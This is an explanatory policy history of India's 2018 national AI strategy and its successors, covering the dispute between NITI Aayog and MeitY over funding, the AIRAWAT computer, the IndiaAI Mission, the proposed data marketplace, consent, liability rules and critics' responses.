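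The resemblance suggests that Intel reused part of the idea, but no link is documented. Intel's announcement does not mention NITI Aayog, the Tata Institute or ICTAIs. INAI's website lists a seven-member governing board with five academics and one Intel executive, so it is hardly the industry-led institution NITI Aayog had in mind. INAI is better evidence that a company, a state government and a university could set up such a centre without ICTAI Inc.

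### The dispute with MeitY

NITI Aayog sent its request for 7,500 crore rupees to the finance ministry's expenditure committee in May 2019. The government had already promised a national AI centre and an AI portal in its February interim budget, and MeitY was planning both. At a meeting of ministries in August, MeitY officials complained that their programme overlapped with NITI Aayog's and asked the finance ministry to intervene, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY’s Conflict Over AI Mission*.

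NITI Aayog seemed to have won the quarrel that September. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, blamed the quarrel for delaying the national centre and reported that the programme would soon begin. Analytics India Magazine's *NITI Aayog To Get ₹7,000 Crore To Execute AI Project* reported that the expenditure committee had approved 7,000 crore rupees (about $987 million) for the period to 2024–25, and that NITI Aayog would probably be the ministry in charge. The committee had cut the total by only 7 percent, but spreading it over a longer period roughly halved the annual amount. The plan still needed the Cabinet's approval.

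MeitY had meanwhile submitted its own proposal, about a seventeenth the size of NITI Aayog's. It requested 400 crore rupees (about $56 million) for the portal, AI applications and trials in health and education. NITI Aayog wanted research centres and a computing platform, so the two plans did not overlap much, judging by the published descriptions. The national centre might have duplicated an ICTAI, but the main disagreement was over who would run the programme.

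In late October the government set up a committee under K. VijayRaghavan, its principal scientific adviser, to remove duplication and assign responsibilities. The other members were the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the top civil servants of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology, as Global Government Forum reported. These three led organisations with their own AI programmes. On 11 December, a year and a half after the 2018 paper, the Ministry of Planning told parliament that implementation details were still "being finalised".

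Meanwhile, in January 2020, NITI Aayog published a paper urging the government to build AIRAWAT for startups, researchers and the proposed centres, according to IndBiz's *NITI Aayog plans cloud platform for next-gen tech*. Around the end of that year, MeitY was given the programme to run and NITI Aayog was limited to helping with planning, according to Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. A NITI Aayog official explained that, with few exceptions, the think tank did not implement programmes. This was a fair description of its mandate, but the mandate was the same in 2019, when NITI Aayog sought 7,500 crore rupees to implement programmes.

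The decision settled who was responsible and delayed the plan further. MeitY began drafting a new proposal with a budget close to NITI Aayog's, but the Cabinet did not approve a national AI programme until March 2024. The AI section of NITI Aayog's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021) covers pilot projects and responsible AI but does not mention COREs, ICTAIs or AIRAWAT. In February 2022 Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, said that sectoral "centres for transformational AI" were under consideration, according to Tech Observer's *Centre to bet big on transformational artificial intelligence* (2022). No centre of that name had been set up in the nearly four years since the strategy was published.

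### The successors

The Department of Science and Technology's mission on cyber-physical systems partly matches the proposed research centres. It set up technology innovation hubs at universities and research institutes, including one for data at the Hyderabad institute that hosts INAI. The Ministry of Planning said in 2019 that the AI part of the mission would follow the 2018 paper. But the mission came first, and NITI Aayog had adapted its two types of centre from the mission's design, so the hubs would very likely exist even without the paper.

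The AIRAWAT computer is the only direct result of these proposals. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a research body under MeitY, installed it in Pune with the ministry's funding, and in 2023 it ranked 75th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its capacity of 200 AI petaflops is twice what NITI Aayog proposed. However, it came five years after the paper, and the COREs and ICTAIs it was meant to serve did not exist. By then, developers of the largest AI models were using far more computing power than the paper had proposed.

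The education ministry's AI Centres of Excellence come closest to the ICTAIs. The government announced three in its 2023 budget and later allotted them 990 crore rupees over five years, or 330 crore each, well within NITI Aayog's range for an ICTAI. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences and IIT Delhi lead the health centre, IIT Kanpur leads the sustainable cities centre and IIT Ropar leads the agriculture centre, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Selects AIIMS, IIT Delhi, Kanpur & Ropar To Lead India's AI* (2025). The government announced a fourth centre, for education, in its 2025 budget and allotted it 500 crore. Mobility is the only one of the five priority sectors without a centre.

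These too are a partial match, because public institutions lead them and companies take part as consortium members. This arrangement may be better for sectors where the public benefit exceeds the profit, but it omits ICTAI Inc. and the freedom from government that NITI Aayog considered essential. Singh's 2022 remarks make it plausible that the ICTAI plan had some influence, but they don't establish it.

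The IndiaAI Mission is the largest successor, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion), of which the Cabinet assigned about 4,560 crore (44 percent) to computing. It is mostly a separate idea, because it pays private companies to supply computing power and subsidises the users, instead of building one shared machine as NITI Aayog had proposed. The initial target was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, according to a parliamentary question in MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). By December 2025 the mission had more than 38,000, almost 50 times the number of chips that AIRAWAT would have needed in 2018, and many of them were far more powerful.

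To develop applications, the IndiaAI Mission runs competitions instead of the permanent institutes NITI Aayog had wanted. One covered healthcare, agriculture, governance, learning disabilities and climate change. The mission shortlisted 30 products for trials with public bodies, then chose five teams whose products would be used nationally, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. Competitions are faster to start and easier to stop than research centres, but they do little to train the researchers NITI Aayog found India lacked.

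Spending on the mission began slowly. The government budgeted about 552 crore rupees for 2024–25 but cut this to 173 crore during the year, less than 2 percent of the mission's total budget. According to Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (February 11, 2026)* (2026), the government told parliament in February 2026 that the mission had laid the foundation for a national AI ecosystem in two years. The growth in computing capacity supports that claim better than the early spending does.

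## Proposals on data, privacy and liability, and how critics received them

Start-ups needed data as well as computing power, and NITI Aayog found that a few large firms held most of the useful data. It proposed the National AI Marketplace (NAIM), where companies would trade data, labelling work and trained models. Trading medical scans, for example, raises questions about consent and about who is liable when a model makes a mistake. NITI Aayog discusses these questions in a separate chapter of the 2018 paper, on responsible AI.

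### A scan in three markets

NITI Aayog gives the example of a diagnostic centre that stores its patients' scans but makes no further use of them. To build a model that predicts disease, the centre would have to hire AI experts and rent computers, which would make it a different kind of business. Through NAIM, it could instead sell access to the scans with the patients' permission.

The centre would first use the labelling market to find people who could mark what each scan shows. Almost anyone can label everyday photographs. The 2018 paper cites a 2004 estimate that 5,000 people playing a computer game around the clock could label all 425 million images on Google in 31 days, or about two images per player per minute. Scans, however, need students or professionals to label them, several labels for each image, and checks by specialists. Labelling would therefore take up the time of the scarce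 doctors whom the finished software is supposed to relieve.

A start-up would then buy access to the labelled scans on the data market, train a model and offer it on the third market, where a hospital might pay for each use. Buyers would need ratings, trial access and protected payments. NITI Aayog expected government bodies and state-owned companies to post the first problems and data, because a marketplace attracts few sellers until it has buyers.

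The argument for the National AI Marketplace (NAIM) is that people were already buying and selling data informally, with no check that patients had agreed. Only large companies could afford to negotiate one contract after another. With open prices, a diagnostic centre could see what its scans were worth, and investors could check how much a start-up needed to spend on data.

### Copying, pricing and consent

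NITI Aayog rejected a central database because owners would not hand over data that is so easy to copy. It preferred an exchange based on blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no participant can alter alone. A diagnostic centre, for example, would keep its scans, and the blockchain would record who had bought access to them. Private firms would run such exchanges under government standards for consent, anonymisation, labelling accuracy and cybersecurity, since the government was not equipped to build them. The paper also suggests that the government might build a first version, so it is unclear whether the government or private firms were supposed to start.

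A blockchain would not stop the start-up from downloading the scans and passing them privately to another firm, and the exchange would have no record of the transfer. Multi-party computation would be a better remedy, because it lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The paper lists it as a research topic and a possible future feature of the platform, but not as part of the initial design.

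Pricing is difficult because the value of data depends on what the buyer already has. The paper notes that a million people's health records are worth more when combined with their education records. The diagnostic centre can't know what data each buyer holds, so it could easily sell too cheaply. The paper calls for a "robust price discovery mechanism" and gives one example, Ocean Protocol, whose users bet on which datasets will prove useful.

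The proposal is weakest on consent. Patients who need a scan cannot easily refuse, and the paper itself says people often agree to share data without knowing how others will use it. It suggests the market could eventually lead to payments for patients but does not explain how. It also does not consider what should happen if a patient withdraws consent after the start-up has trained its model.

The model can also expose private information about patients. NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), a later paper on responsible AI, describes an attack in which an outsider queries a trained model to learn whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If the training data came only from cancer patients, finding that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The 2018 paper describes a possible defence, differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can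 learn about one person from a result based on many people's data. But it treats this as a subject for research and does not require it for models sold on NAIM.

### Jobs in data labelling

NITI Aayog hoped that data labelling would employ people who lost outsourcing jobs to automation. It said India could use "labour cost arbitrage", doing the work for foreign clients at lower Indian wages. It also suggested tax holidays and letting companies count support for these jobs towards their legally required social spending.

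The paper's model was Samasource, a company that recruits poor people, trains them for three weeks in image labelling, and finds them work for clients such as Google and Walmart. Samasource had hired nearly 8,000 people in four countries since 2008. These jobs benefit the workers, but they are little evidence for the large-scale employment the paper called for.

The plan also relies on wages staying low, and the paper attaches no pay conditions to the tax breaks. A few pages later, it criticises India's IT industry for being content with traditional client services. Labelling images for foreign AI companies would continue that pattern, unless the workers also built the Indian datasets that the paper called for.

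### Fairness, transparency and privacy

The responsible-AI chapter argues that algorithms that follow data are not necessarily neutral, since the data may contain old prejudices. Until researchers find a more general method, it proposes looking for bias in each application, measuring its effect and reducing it. It adds that officials and judges are biased too, so an algorithm might improve on them, but that AI should still meet much higher standards.

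NITI Aayog wanted AI systems to explain their decisions rather than disclose their code, which few customers could understand. It also warned that too much disclosure lets people game a system. A loan applicant who knows exactly how a model scores applications could change theirs to score higher without becoming more likely to repay.

The paper endorses seven privacy principles from the Srikrishna committee, which was drafting a data protection law for the government. People should give informed consent, and organisations should collect only the data they need and answer for how they use it. The law should cover the state as well as business and should not depend on any particular technology. A regulator should enforce it, with penalties large enough to deter. The paper also recommends privacy rules for individual sectors, self-regulation by companies, and a public awareness campaign in several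 languages.

The strategy proposed ethics councils at the COREs and ICTAIs to set research standards and monitor compliance. The councils would have had no authority over companies outside those centres, and without the centres they would have had no institution to host them.

### Four rules on liability

NITI Aayog wanted to treat AI failures as airlines treat crashes, by finding the part that failed and preventing a repeat. It offered four rules as one possible framework for damages. Such a framework could apply if a start-up's model missed a tumour, a hospital relied on the result, and a patient started treatment a year late.

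| Rule | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligence test | The patient must show that the start-up was careless. Under strict liability, it would be enough to show that a faulty product caused the harm. |
| Safe harbour | The start-up owes little or nothing if it took appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve the model. |
| Proportionate damages | If the start-up is 30 percent responsible and the hospital 70 percent, each pays only its share. |
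| Actual harm | The patient can sue over the delay. Someone who only fears that the model misread a scan cannot. |

All four rules favour the developer. The best defence is that even a careful developer's model will miss some tumours, and a small company might never release a useful tool if one miss could bankrupt it. But under these rules, the patient often bears the loss from those misses. If the start-up has closed, for example, the patient loses 30 percent of the damages. Under joint and several liability, which the paper rejects, the hospital would have to pay the whole amount.

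A patient who cannot see how the company built and tested its model would also find it hard to prove negligence. NITI Aayog acknowledged much of this in 2021, writing that courts will struggle to trace an error to one party when many contribute to an opaque system, and that developers who face no consequences have less reason to be careful.

One of its examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on their drivers. Uber changed its practices afterwards, much as an airline would after a crash. NITI Aayog still found it hard to say who was liable, so the kind of investigation it recommended in 2018 does not settle who should pay.

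### The reception in 2018

Two Indian digital-rights groups published detailed responses that June. The Centre for Internet and Society welcomed a fuller discussion of ethics than the commerce ministry's task force had provided, and liked the idea of private marketplaces under public rules. SFLC.in's *Welcome AI!* called the data marketplace one of the strategy's most innovative suggestions, but wanted a strong data protection law, with penalties, before it opened. The strategy recommends both but does not specify which should come first.

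The Centre for Internet and Society objected that the paper offered no regulatory tools for fairness, such as discrimination impact assessments or investigations by a privacy regulator. It also noted that definitions of fairness can conflict. For example, a lending model often can't both approve equal shares of two groups and apply the same cut-off to everyone. These objections hold, because the paper advises finding and reducing bias without specifying who must do it or what counts as success. The Centre was less fair in criticising the belief that more data will correct bias, since the paper itself disputes the idea that large datasets make algorithms neutral.

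The Centre also complained that the paper failed to discuss data minimisation or a right to an explanation. The paper does mention both briefly. It lists minimisation among the seven principles and notes that French law gives people a right to an explanation of official decisions made by algorithms. But it never addresses the conflict between minimisation, which means collecting as little data as possible, and NAIM, which would pay the diagnostic centre to collect more.

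SFLC.in doubted that self-regulation and safe harbours would work in cases of gross negligence or with new technology. The paper's wording mostly answers the doubt about negligence, because a grossly negligent company would not have taken the appropriate steps that earn protection. The doubt about new technology is stronger, since nobody may know yet what those steps are. The Centre for Internet and Society sensibly proposed developing testing standards for areas such as healthcare and transport before discussing safe harbours. It also wanted human oversight wherever AI posed serious risks, and an off switch for every AI system that moves.

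Both groups wanted the government's own use of AI to be open to public scrutiny. The paper barely addresses this, although it recommends police surveillance and praises Surat's cameras. Both groups also feared that wider patenting of algorithms would let large companies shut out small ones. The paper left changes to intellectual property law to a task force, so the groups were objecting to a likely change more than a settled proposal.

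The Centre for Internet and Society criticised NITI Aayog for releasing the paper quietly, without inviting public comments. In July 2020, perhaps in response, NITI Aayog published a draft on responsible AI and invited comments. In *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document*, the Centre's researchers Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020) called the draft a significant statement of intent and saw it as building on the 2018 paper. The Centre still wanted a framework that could be put into practice.

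In 2021, NITI Aayog said its 2018 paper had "successfully" put AI at the centre of the government's reform agenda. That is plausible given how often ministers cited the paper, but it concerns attention rather than results. Looking ahead to 2022, *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, reviewed NITI Aayog's approach to regulation but addressed its advice to MeitY, which was taking over as the lead ministry.

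### The responsible-AI papers of 2021

NITI Aayog published its final version in two parts. The first part, from February 2021, derives seven principles from the Indian Constitution: safety, equality, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, accountability and positive human values. Microsoft arranged some of the legal input, so a large AI vendor had a part in the work, as Accenture had in 2018.

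The first part also describes a safeguard close to what the Centre had asked for. India's public health insurance scheme uses AI to flag suspicious claims, but a flag never stops a patient's treatment. Staff investigate the claim, and the scheme delays only the payment to the hospital. The software supplier's fee depends partly on how many of its flags turn out to be correct, so the supplier has a reason to avoid false accusations.

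The second part of *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) recommended stricter rules for AI that could do more harm. Self-regulation, which the 2018 paper had encouraged generally, would be mainly for low-risk uses. Where the risk was unclear, regulators would first allow limited trials. Public bodies would have to require responsible practices when they bought AI, which partly answers the complaint about government use.

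Satish and Syal proposed one independent Council for Ethics and Technology, instead of ethics councils at each research centre, to advise regulators across the digital sector. The 2018 strategy had offered four rules as a possible framework for liability, but Satish and Syal listed liability as a subject for further research.

### The data protection act and the dataset platform

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, five years after the paper called for such a law. Most of it has not yet taken effect. Individuals' rights, companies' duties and the penalty process are due to start on 13 May 2027, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

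One part that began in November 2026 bears directly on NAIM's problem with consent, because it lets companies apply to become consent managers, licensed services through which people give, review and withdraw permission to use their data. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, explains that these companies answer to the individual, not to the business that wants the data. A patient could use one to see who had permission to use a scan and to withdraw that permission, but this would not remove what a model had already learned from the scan.

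Applications go to the Data Protection Board, which had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). MeitY had advertised the five posts in May. Of the seven principles, consent and penalties therefore remain on paper, but structured enforcement has barely begun.

The principle that the law should cover the state equally has fared worse. In *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, Chakravarty (2026) criticises the act for letting the state process personal data without consent. This matters for the 2018 plans because many of the proposed AI uses, from school records to street cameras, involve data the state collects.

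The IndiaAI Mission opened its dataset platform, AIKosh, in March 2025. The platform carries forward the 2018 proposal to open up government data and, as NAIM would have done, offers developers data and models in one place. But because AIKosh is a shared library rather than a blockchain-based market, it avoids the pricing problem and gives a private diagnostic centre little incentive to contribute its scans.

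### The AI Governance Guidelines of 2025

MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. The process was much more open than in 2018. An earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*. The final version takes its seven principles from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, rather than from NITI Aayog's 2021 list. Both lists include fairness, accountability and understandable systems, but the new one adds "Innovation over Restraint" and no longer treats privacy as a separate principle, according to BestMediaInfo's *MeitY’s new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework*.

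The Guidelines keep the light regulation that NITI Aayog favoured in 2018. They rely on existing regulators and voluntary measures, and regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as the law firm AZB & Partners (2025) explains. The critics' doubts about self-regulation therefore also apply to the Guidelines.

On liability, the Guidelines propose adapting existing laws and making responsibility "graded" according to a party's role and the level of risk. This is similar to the proportionate damages proposed in 2018. The Guidelines are only guidance, so the patient with the missed tumour would still have to sue under laws that Parliament did not write with AI in mind.
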